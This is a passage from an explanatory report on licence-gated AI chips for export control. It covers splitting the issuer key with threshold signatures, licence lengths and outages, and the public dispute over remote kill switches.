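Petrie suggests using different issuer keys for different batches of chips. With 100 keys for a million chips, one stolen key would unlock 10,000. That is still a large cluster, and a smuggler with the key would try to buy chips from that batch.

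This advice conflicts with Petrie's preference for building the public key into the circuit. Chips made from the same photomasks (the stencils that pattern a chip) all have the same circuit, so giving 100 batches their own keys would require 100 versions of at least one mask, and masks for advanced chips are expensive. Setting the keys with fuses would cost almost nothing but would bring back the risk of misconfiguration that he wanted to avoid. He could perhaps build all 100 public keys into every chip and use fuses to choose one, which would at least stop anyone from installing a key of their own.

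The keys also have to be separate in practice. An intruder who can copy one key from an HSM can probably copy the other 99 if they are in the same machine. Microsoft's consumer key should not have worked for government accounts, but a faulty check accepted it. A chip that accepted a licence signed for another batch would have the same fault.

### Spare keys and who would install them

A chip could store several public keys and a way to retire each of them. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra has 16 slots for the maker's key hashes, and each slot has separate revocation fuses for ECDSA, LMS and ML-DSA signatures. The chip can blow these fuses after sale. Caliptra's fuse map lists no revocation fuses for the eight hashes that control debug unlocking, the part of Caliptra most like a licence gate. A maker that adapted debug unlocking for licensing would have to add such fuses.

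The issuer can easily combine revocation with renewal. It signs the next licence with key 2, and the chip blows the fuse for key 1 when it accepts that licence. Most honest data centres would then stop accepting the stolen key within a month. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar scheme for firmware, in which each licence states a minimum version and the chip does not work with an older one.

An owner who has the stolen key can avoid revocation by never loading a licence signed with key 2. Revocation therefore cannot recover chips the thief already has, but it protects chips stolen or smuggled later, because their fuses will already be blown. It would be most valuable if the issuer discovered the key theft before many chips had gone missing.

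The chip could retire keys without the owner's help by moving to the next one after every four monthly licences. Sixteen keys would last more than five years, and a stolen key would unlock a chip for four months at most. But chips of different ages would be on different keys, so the issuer would have most of the sixteen in use at once, and a thief might steal several together. Frequent restarts would also use up the keys early.

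### Splitting a secret into shares

The issuer can instead split the key so that no single machine holds enough of it to sign. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which treats the key as a point on a hidden line or curve.

Take the toy private key from earlier, 7, with arithmetic modulo 23. To split it among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

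f(x) = 7 + 5x

The shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22, and the key is the value at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work it out. For the first two holders, the formula is

key = 2 × 12 − 17 = 7

One share reveals nothing about the key. If the first holder knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, every key from 0 to 22 is still possible, because a line through that point can be drawn for each of them. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

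The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key. They add a second random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x, to the first. The new shares are 16, 2 and 11, and the first two still give 2 × 16 − 2 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. Someone who stole the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would get 2 × 12 − 2 = 22 instead of 7. This suits a chip with a fixed public key, because the issuer can invalidate a stolen share, provided the thief still has too few shares to recover the key and every holder erases the old ones.

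### Signing without putting the key together

If the holders combined their shares each time they signed a licence, the whole key would briefly be in one place, where a thief could take it. A threshold signature avoids this. RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), specifies a widely discussed version.

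FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use the same kind of curve as ECDSA but simpler arithmetic. A single signer with private key sk picks a secret random number k and computes the point R = k × P. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, and calculates

z = k + c · sk

The signature is (R, z). Because z is a plain sum, several people can each calculate part of it. ECDSA signing is much harder to split because it divides by k.

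With FROST, the holders sign a licence in two rounds:

1. Each participating holder i picks two secret one-time numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the points dᵢ × P and eᵢ × P to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the licence and the full list of points. Each participant hashes them to get a factor ρᵢ, works out R and c, and returns

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ · eᵢ + c · λᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is its multiplier in the recovery formula. In the example, the multipliers for the first two holders are 2 and −1. The coordinator adds the parts to get z. Suppose c is 3 and the one-time numbers contribute 4 and 6. The first holder returns 4 + 3 × 2 × 12 = 76, which is 7 modulo 23. The second returns 6 − 3 × 17 = −45, which is 1 modulo 23. The two parts add to 8. A single signer with k = 10 would get 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which is also 8 modulo 23.

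The chip verifies an ordinary signature and needs only one public key. The coordinator never has access to a key share, so an intruder there could block licences but not forge them. The factor ρᵢ ties each holder's part of the signature to one licence and one set of participants, which prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier designs.

FROST also reverses the earlier advice to calculate k from the message. A single signer can do this safely, but Connolly and colleagues warn that doing it in a group can expose the key. A dishonest participant could ask for the same licence three times and change only its own contribution. The honest participant would reuse dᵢ and eᵢ while ρᵢ and c changed each time, so its three answers would give three equations in the three unknowns dᵢ, eᵢ and its key share. Each holder therefore mixes 32 fresh random bytes with its share to produce each one-time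 number.

One uncooperative participant can spoil a signature by sending a bad part or none at all. The coordinator can identify a bad part and try again with someone else. FROST is not secure against attacks by quantum computers, and RFC 9591 is not an official internet standard.

Having a trusted dealer create the shares is simple, but the dealer briefly has the whole key. The holders can instead generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. If the public key is built into the silicon, they would have to do this before the maker finishes the chip's masks, perhaps two years before the first sale.

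### NIST's work on threshold signatures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a final call for threshold schemes in January 2026. NIST (2026) says that public analysis of the submissions will support a report on the techniques, and that the report may recommend further steps, but the call itself does not create a standard.

By November NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals, including FROST, several ways to produce ordinary ECDSA signatures jointly, and three schemes for the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. It had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. Its own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since 2022, according to NIST's list of publications. A maker that finalises a chip in 2027 will therefore probably have to do so without a NIST standard for threshold signatures. The effect is limited, because the chip only has to check a normal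 signature, and the issuer can change how the holders produce it.

### A chip that counts signatures

The chip could also check several ordinary signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this in their discussion of firmware updates. The chip stores a list of n authorised public keys and accepts an update once it has found valid signatures from k different keys on the list. The keys must be different because otherwise one party could supply all k signatures.

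Storing five keys and checking three signatures takes slightly more space than FROST. Five P-384 public keys occupy 480 bytes, and three signatures occupy 288. In the embedded design, building five keys into each of 10,000 blocks would use about 0.05% of an H100's transistors if each stored bit needs one transistor. Each block would check three signatures instead of one, which would still take only a few milliseconds.

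Separate signatures have some practical advantages. Each party can create its own key and sign without exchanging messages with the others. The parties could use ML-DSA today, with no need for a threshold version. Anyone can also see who approved a licence, whereas a FROST signature looks the same whichever holders took part. But replacing a party means changing a public key on every chip, while FROST holders can issue new shares without changing the chips.

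FROST seems the better choice for a gate built into silicon by a single regulator with several offices. Rival governments would probably prefer separate signatures, because they would want to know who approved what.

### How many holders should have to sign

Requiring more signers makes theft harder but loss more likely. Suppose each share has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of loss in a year, and that every theft and loss is independent. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, a thief needs at least three shares:

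10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

That is about 0.008%, or one chance in 13,000. Nobody can sign if at least three shares are lost, so the chance of losing the key is the same.

| Shares needed | Thief can sign | Nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided key | 2% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.00008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.38% |
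| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

Requiring all five shares makes the risk of theft negligible, but losing any one of them would stop every chip from renewing its licence. An issuer more worried about theft than accidental loss might require four of the five, especially if each holder keeps a well-protected backup, although thieves could also steal the backups.

These figures cover one year, and stolen shares accumulate. After five years without replacement, each share has a 9.6% chance of having been stolen, and the chance that a thief has three of the five rises to 0.76%. If the holders replace their shares every year, a thief has to steal three within one year, and the five-year risk is only about 0.04%.

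The calculation also covers only the issuer key. If the maker signs firmware with one key that has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that someone can unlock the chips stays at about 2%, however carefully the issuer splits its own key. A firmware design therefore needs to split both keys.

### When several shares fail together

The independence assumption is optimistic because, if all five holders use the same model of HSM, a single flaw could expose every share. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of such a flaw would raise the risk for 3-of-5 from 0.008% to about 0.51%, roughly 65 times as high. Adding more holders with the same HSM would hardly reduce this risk.

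Shared staff and shared jurisdictions create similar risks. A contractor who maintains three of the machines could copy three shares, and a government with three holders on its territory could order them to sign. To prevent this in a 3-of-5 arrangement, no supplier, employee or government should be able to reach more than two shares. This limit also protects against loss, because if one of them loses two shares, the other three can still sign. Meeting it requires HSMs from at least three makers and holders in at least three countries.

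The Ronin network, which moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, needed signatures from five of its nine validators. In March 2022 thieves obtained five keys and took about $620 million. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the five validators whose keys they obtained. It had also once had permission to sign for the fifth, and nobody had fully withdrawn that access, so the thieves mostly needed to compromise one company rather than five separate parties.

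Splitting the key does not prevent misuse if every holder signs whatever the coordinator sends. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check a message before signing it. To check a licence, each holder would need its own records of which chips are approved and who owns them. Five organisations would then each have to keep a separate, accurate list of perhaps a million chips, which may well cost more than the cryptography. If they all copied one list every night, an intruder would only have to alter that list to deceive them all.

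### Control by several states

Governments might also want to share control because they do not trust one another. In his firmware paper, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, could sign each licence. Chip makers could still deliver the licences, but he would not let them decide whether to grant one, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing.

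Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a broader proposal in which a tamper-proof processor beside the AI chip enforces rules about the chip's use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control those rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several versions. In the basic one, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. The rules expire after a set time, for example three months, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend them. One state could therefore block a new rule without being able to shut down everyone's chips.

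The report also considers requiring k of n votes to approve a change, and warns that a majority could use this to throttle chips favoured by one state. It expects major powers to insist on a veto, which takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as the report says. For example, if a change needs three of five votes, a state with two cannot stop the other three from passing it.

For operating licences, the same report suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. No state could then disable another's chips unless all the others agreed. But this 1-of-n arrangement is the weakest possible against theft, because a thief needs only one key. With five states and the earlier 2% figure, the chance that a thief gets a working key is 9.6% a year. Each state could also license any smuggled chip. That may be tolerable in a treaty among equals, but the arrangement would be useless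 for export controls if one of the states were a target of them.

If two rival states both had to sign every licence, neither could secretly keep an undeclared data centre running. Either could also stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, so both would have to want the agreement very much.

Secret signing is possible in most of these arrangements. A state that can sign alone might claim that a shipment of chips was lost at sea while continuing to license them. The report suggests keeping each state's key in a secure device that puts a serial number on everything it signs. If a state published licences 4,100 and 4,151 but nothing in between, the others could ask about the missing fifty. They would also need to be sure that the state had no second copy of the key outside the device. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party did not sign something would probably require evidence from every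 device that holds its key. The flexHEG report leaves the details to further research.

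## When the issuer is unreachable, loses its key or refuses

A licence-gated chip will stop working for a hospital or university that has done nothing wrong if the issuer's servers fail, or if the issuer loses its key or refuses to answer. The chip cannot distinguish these cases from one another, or from a smuggler unplugging the network cable, because in every case it receives no valid licence. Any grace period that keeps the chip running for an honest owner during an outage therefore also keeps it running for a smuggler.

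### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence has length T, and each chip requests a new one when half its allowance is left, with the issuer restoring the allowance to T. An honest owner's chip then has at least T/2 left when an outage begins, so it can keep running through any outage shorter than that. A diverted chip has between T/2 and T left when the issuer stops renewing its licence, or 3T/4 on average.

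| Licence length | Outage that every chip survives | Longest a diverted chip runs | Average for a diverted chip | Requests per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 18 hours | 730 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 5.25 days | 104 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | 24 |

More frequent renewal requests help honest owners a little. If a chip with a one-day licence requested a new one every 2.4 hours, it would always have at least 21.6 hours left, but the issuer would have to answer five times as many requests as it would if the chip renewed every 12 hours.

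For export control, a one-month licence looks short enough. A smuggled chip that might have worked for five years would run for another 22.5 days on average once renewals stop, about 1.2% of those five years. One-day licences would cut this to 18 hours, but they would expose lawful owners to outages at the issuer. If an issuer with a million chips on one-day licences went down for 24 hours, each chip would lose six hours of work on average, for a total of 250,000 chip-days. Weekly licences would prevent that loss, and would give a smuggler with 10,000 chips only 45,000 more chip-days than daily ones.

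Petrie also has emergencies in mind, such as an AI company discovering that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Waiting a month for licences to run out would be far too slow. Switching to shorter licences on the day of the discovery would not solve this, because chips would keep the allowance they had already loaded. Whoever sets T therefore has to decide in advance whether the scheme is for catching smugglers or for stopping everyone's chips quickly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which is a compromise between the two.

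### A power cut during an outage

The table applies only while the power stays on. In Petrie's embedded design, every block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. If a data centre loses power while the issuer is unreachable, the whole site stays locked until the issuer is reachable again, even if its chips had 29 days of allowance left.

A power cut and a network outage may well happen together, since a storm or an earthquake can cause both. Ordinary restarts would also leave chips locked while the issuer is unreachable. If chips restart once a month on average, a three-day outage at the issuer would lock nearly 10% of them, however long their licences were. A training run on 10,000 chips would then have to stop, or continue on the roughly 9,000 that still worked.

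Petrie's choice not to save the block's allowance is understandable, because the block then needs no permanent memory and an attacker has no saved allowance to restore. But it makes long licences much less useful as protection against outages, and his suggestion of licences lasting several days does not address this problem.

### Ways to keep lawful chips running

The chip could save its remaining allowance before the power fails. If it used ordinary flash, an owner could copy the saved value and restore it later. Fuses are safer, but nobody can reset them, so they can only record how much work the chip has done.

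That may be enough if each licence sets a limit on the chip's lifetime total. Suppose a chip blows one fuse at the start of each day of work and has blown 412. The issuer signs a licence that lets this chip work until the total reaches 430. After a power cut, the owner loads the same licence again and the chip continues for the remaining 18 days. Replaying the licence does no harm because the limit stays at 430. Five years would take about 1,825 fuses, which is reasonable for one gate but not for each of 10,000 blocks. The owner would also lose the rest of that day's work with each restart.

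A cheaper remedy is to let the owner start the chip without a licence in an emergency, for 24 hours at a time and at most 20 times in its life. The chip would blow a fuse at each emergency start, and would not have to detect whether the issuer was down. A smuggler would use all 20 starts, but they would add only 20 days to the chip's working life, about 1% if that life is five years. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need 200,000 fuses, 20 per block, which is a hundredth of what Petrie's permanent licence counters would need for as many blocks. This looks like the best value of the remedies, provided that owners save the emergency starts for real outages.

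The issuer could also sign reserve licences in advance for the owner to keep in a safe. This works with numbered licences but not with random nonces. Two seven-day reserve licences would let an honest owner keep running the accelerators for two weeks without the issuer, but would also give a smuggler two more weeks of use.

A chip could slow down at the end of its allowance instead of stopping. A hospital might manage for a few days at a tenth of the usual speed, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 for as long as the chips lasted. Restricting the links between chips might be better. An unlicensed accelerator could then keep analysing scans on its own but could not easily join thousands of others to train a large model, though a smuggler could still use it to run small models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on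 these links as a separate control from chip kill switches.

If the issuer is working and only the connection has failed, Petrie suggests using a satellite link or physically transporting storage devices. A site with 100,000 chips, 1,000 blocks on each and a 16-byte nonce per block would have to send 1.6 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes at 10 megabits a second. The licences, at 64 bytes per signature, would take 85 minutes to come back. A courier can carry the nonces or the licences on a memory stick, but the chips must stay powered throughout the journey or the licences will be useless.

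### Signing for a million chips

An issuer can also become unreachable because it has too much to sign. On Petrie's figures, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need about 23,000 signatures a second. If the issuer signed one hash tree per chip instead, the load would fall to about 23 a second. Each block would then need ten extra 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, because ten levels of pairs are enough for 1,024 nonces. The owner's server can calculate these hashes, so they don't have to cross the network.

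HSMs vary greatly in speed. The French manufacturer Thales advertises about 20,000 ECDSA signatures a second for its fastest Luna network model. Yubico's thumb-sized YubiHSM 2 takes about 73 milliseconds per signature, or roughly 14 a second. Two of the Luna machines could therefore handle the average load without a hash tree, while two YubiHSMs would need a hash tree to do so.

The peaks are harder. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips recovers from a power cut and every block asks for a licence at once:

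| | One signature per block | One signature per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Time on one fast HSM | 83 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Time on one YubiHSM 2 | 83 days | 2 hours |

These times assume that the HSM does nothing else. An issuer that signed for every block would therefore need many spare machines, or it would have to queue requests, and other sites' renewals might wait behind the emergency. The load matters even more if several holders must sign each licence together, because each needs enough capacity for the peak.

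An owner could abuse the tree by building a much larger one that included nonces from smuggled chips, because the issuer would see only the value at the top. A tree with twenty levels could hold the nonces of 1,000 chips, so one signature could license all of them. Each block should therefore reject any licence with more than ten hashes. The issuer could also ask for the full list of nonces and rebuild the tree, though it would still need attestation to know which chip had produced them.

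### Lost keys and a jammed safe

Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's key would permanently disable the chips. With monthly licences, a million accelerators worth $30 billion would stop within a month, and any that restarted would stop sooner. An attacker who wanted to cause damage or demand a ransom might prefer this to stealing the key and using it quietly.

His remedies are encrypted backups in several places, certified HSMs and strict control over who can enter the buildings. However, each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A maker could instead build a second public key into the chip and keep the matching private key offline in another country. If the first private key were lost, the second would restore the service, and neither would need to be copied.

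People who look after important keys sometimes can't reach them. The internet's domain name system turns names into numerical addresses, and its root key lets computers check that the answers are genuine. Four times a year, officials and volunteers meet in a guarded building to sign the keys for the next quarter. In February 2020, the lock on a safe in the California building jammed the day before a meeting, which was delayed a few days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Internet users noticed nothing, because the new signatures were not due to take effect until April.

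When the pandemic made travel difficult in spring 2020, the organisers of the domain name system's root key ceremony signed nine months of keys in one session. An issuer of numbered licences could prepare for a crisis in the same way, but it would give up control over every chip it covered for nine months. The domain name system doesn't involve this tradeoff because nobody wants to switch off the root.

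In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design systems like these, could not decrypt the result of its own election. Decryption required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee lost his. The association reran the election under a new key and required only two of the three parts. A chip with one public key built into its circuit cannot switch to a new key, so an issuer that required every key holder to sign would be taking a much greater risk.

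An issuer can also give wrong answers while it still has its key. In August 2007 Microsoft mistakenly put unfinished software on the servers that checked whether copies of Windows were genuine, and for about 19 hours the servers rejected legitimate customers. Microsoft said that fewer than 12,000 computers were affected. Those running Windows Vista lost some features. Microsoft pointed out that a complete outage would have done no harm, because Windows treated a copy as genuine if the servers did not reply.

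A licence-gated accelerator has to be designed on the opposite assumption. If an issuer refused every request for 19 hours, about 58% of chips on one-day licences would stop, even if all of them normally renewed halfway through each licence. With weekly licences, only chips that restarted during those hours would stop.

### When the issuer does not want to sign

A bankrupt issuer may stop answering unlock requests, so chips could stop working even though nobody decided that they should. When the Dutch electric bicycle maker VanMoof went bankrupt in July 2023, owners feared that they would no longer be able to unlock their bicycles by phone, because the app obtained each bicycle's digital key from VanMoof's servers. Cowboy, a Belgian competitor, quickly released an app that let owners save their keys while the servers were still running. Owners of licensed accelerators could not save the issuer's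 key in this way, because it has to stay secret from them. A bankruptcy administrator might also treat the key as an asset and sell it to the highest bidder, who could be a smuggler.

An issuer serving a million chips will regularly refuse valid requests by mistake. Suppose its fraud checks wrongly refuse one request in a thousand, and each licence is renewed halfway through its term. There would be 24,000 wrongful refusals a year with monthly licences and 730,000 with daily ones. Most would be harmless if the owner could correct the record and ask again, but someone would have to deal with the complaints.

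Foreign buyers worry most about refusal on political orders. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that tracking chips and disabling them remotely would transfer an enormous amount of power to the United States. He compares this to the American F-35 fighter, which some allies suspected of having a secret kill switch. It has none, he writes, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that America can withhold. A licence-gated chip would create that kind of dependence deliberately. Withholding a licence would also take effect much faster than withholding aircraft updates, because the chip would stop on a known date rather than become less useful over months.

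Sharma's *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026, found no widely documented case in which a company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export-control violation. That same month, however, NVIDIA stopped shipping new Hopper chips to China even though the US government had approved the sales, which had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. Customers in China kept the chips they had already bought. If those chips had needed monthly licences from NVIDIA, an unexplained refusal to renew them could have stopped all the chips within a month.

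### The argument over kill switches

China publicly raised the risk of remote shutdown before any licence-gated AI chip existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had announced that it could resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the company denied having any back door for remote access or control.

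According to TRT World, the regulator relied on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. The episode is weak evidence that the H20 had a kill switch, but it shows how a major buyer may react to the mere possibility of one.

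NVIDIA answered both governments the following Tuesday, 5 August, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post in English and Chinese. BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* describes the post as an appeal to American policymakers to drop such ideas. NVIDIA argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It said a kill switch would violate the normal engineering principle of protecting a system with several layers so that one fault cannot shut it down. The company compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and said features like remote wiping on a phone are different because they are optional and the user controls them.

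Part of this argument concerns secret controls, which NVIDIA describes as working without the user's knowledge or consent. A licence gate need not be secret. Petrie has published his design, and an owner would know about the gate before buying the chip. But if every maker has to include a gate, knowing about it beforehand does not amount to much consent. The objection about a single point of failure also applies equally to public and hidden gates. Splitting the issuer key among several holders reduces the danger of theft but does not help an owner whom all the holders have agreed to refuse.

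NVIDIA's example of the Clipper chip is less convincing. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys to listen in. A licence issuer's key cannot decrypt anything, so a thief who stole it could not read a customer's data. Clipper's best-known flaw also harmed the government more than the users. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge a short check value and keep the encryption while blocking official access. The closest parallel in licensing would be an owner who bypasses the licence check.

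Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, had made that objection more than a year before NVIDIA's post. He compared licensing to digital rights management, the technology that tries to stop people copying films and games. He argued that the implementation would have to be nearly perfect because it would be hard to fix once an adversary had the hardware. His test for an adequate implementation was that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design fails this test if one software bug unlocks every chip, but it may pass if an attacker must extract a separate key from each one. Rohlf added that the mechanism would achieve nothing unless every sufficiently powerful GPU had it, because buyers would choose one without it.

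Rohlf expects the gate to be too weak and NVIDIA expects it to be too powerful, and both could be right. A smuggler with a laboratory might bypass the gate, while a law-abiding hospital without one remains dependent on the issuer. Petrie's thousands of blocks directly address Rohlf's test, at least for physical attacks. He addresses NVIDIA's objection less fully. He says that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, and his countermeasures deal with lost keys and failed networks, but he does not say who decides what is legitimate.

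Other proponents have replied by defending a more limited measure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports checks that estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. It says that the software could not disable a chip or slow it down, and that the chip would keep working even if someone moved it to another country. It also quotes NVIDIA's own remark that software features under the user's control are not hardware back doors. These are good arguments for location checks, but they do not apply to a licence gate, which can stop a chip by design.

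Some proponents want chips to stop working in certain circumstances. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes kill switches among the controls for data centres. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a chip could deactivate itself if moved to an unauthorised area. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the Action Fund. A foreign buyer therefore has some reason to doubt assurances that location checks will never lead to remote shutdown.

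Remote disabling has clearer support when the lawful owner asks for it. In 2022 Russian troops reportedly took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. The dealer and whoever controlled the lock both wanted the machinery disabled. Under export controls, the person holding the chip may have paid for it and may not want the issuer to disable it.

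Buyers who object might turn to other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if customers associated American chips with built-in enforcement. That would probably take years. The European Union wants a 20% share of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7%. Until then, many buyers would have to choose between a licensed American chip and a slower one.

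The case for some kind of control had grown stronger by December 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain and said the chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said the company had used its existing remedy, refusing further sales, against Megaspeed, a technology company, after NVIDIA could not carry out some inspections of shipments, though it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

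A licence gate would give the issuer control over chips already delivered, which a refusal to sell does not. But the Megaspeed case also shows that an issuer might have to act on suspicion, choosing between renewing licences for chips it could not find and withholding them from a customer against whom it had no proof.

In a 2025 blog post, NVIDIA praised monitoring software that customers chose to use. It now requires such software for some foreign cloud companies, but it has not announced any function that would disable their chips.

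### Time to appeal

The licence length also determines how much notice an owner gets of a refusal. If licences are renewed halfway through their term, a refused owner has 15 days to object before the chip stops with a monthly licence and 12 hours with a daily one, which is too short to find a lawyer. In Petrie's embedded design, a power cut during the appeal would end the notice period early.

The issuer could grant one-day licences while it considers an appeal. The owner could keep working, and a chip that turned out to be smuggled would stop soon after the decision. The chip would need no changes, because the issuer chooses the allowance in each licence. However, the issuer would have to cooperate, and an owner might doubt that it would if the same government had ordered the refusal.

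A separate appeal body could have its own signing key. The chip would store the public keys of both the issuer and the appeal body, but accept a smaller allowance from the appeal body, say seven days at a time, much as Caliptra gives different keys different levels of access. The appeal body could then overrule the issuer without the issuer's cooperation. But thieves could also steal the appeal body's key and use it to renew smuggled chips every week. A court could avoid this risk by ordering the issuer to sign, but a company in Malaysia may not expect an American court to help it in a dispute over national security.

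### Escrow and unlocking old chips

Owners would also want protection against the issuer disappearing for good. Businesses that depend on a small supplier's software sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. For a licensed chip, the third party could hold either a backup of the issuer key for a successor to use or a permanent licence for each chip.

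A permanent licence needs no nonce, because loading it twice gives the owner nothing extra. It needs only the chip's identity, an instruction to unlock permanently and the issuer's signature. At 200 bytes each, a million licences would fit in 200 megabytes. If the chip has no spare fuse to record that it is unlocked, the owner can load the licence again after each restart. In the embedded design, though, each block would need access to its chip's identity, or one permanent licence would unlock every chip.

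If the chip unlocked itself after, say, a year without contact from the issuer, a smuggler could keep it disconnected from the network for a year and then have an unlocked chip. The chip cannot detect whether the issuer has gone, so a person or organisation outside the data centre has to decide.

A thief who copied that third party's file of permanent licences could unlock every chip on the list, and the issuer could not withdraw the licences. Splitting a backup of the issuer key among holders in different countries would be safer against theft, and would let the successor refuse a licence for a smuggled chip. Owners might prefer permanent licences because the successor could also refuse to license their chips.

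Chips will also outlast the reasons for controlling them, because export policy can change much faster than hardware wears out. The H200 went on sale in 2024 as one of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, and the US Commerce Department approved it for sale in China in January 2026. If H200s had carried licence gates, their owners could reasonably have asked why they still had to renew every month. An unlocked chip would also be easier to sell second-hand, since the buyer would not need the issuer's approval.

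When a chip model no longer needs to be controlled, the issuer could send each registered owner a permanent licence. If the issuer has used a different key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests for limiting theft, it could instead publish the private key for that batch. Any owner could then sign licences on a laptop, including after a restart, and the chips would no longer depend on anyone's servers.

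Publication would also unlock every smuggled chip in the batch, and the issuer could not reverse it. An old accelerator may be too slow to matter by itself, but 100,000 of them could still train a large model. The issuer would therefore have to judge what the whole batch could do if it were gathered in one place. It should do this before the first sale so that it can tell buyers in advance how long their chips will need a licence.
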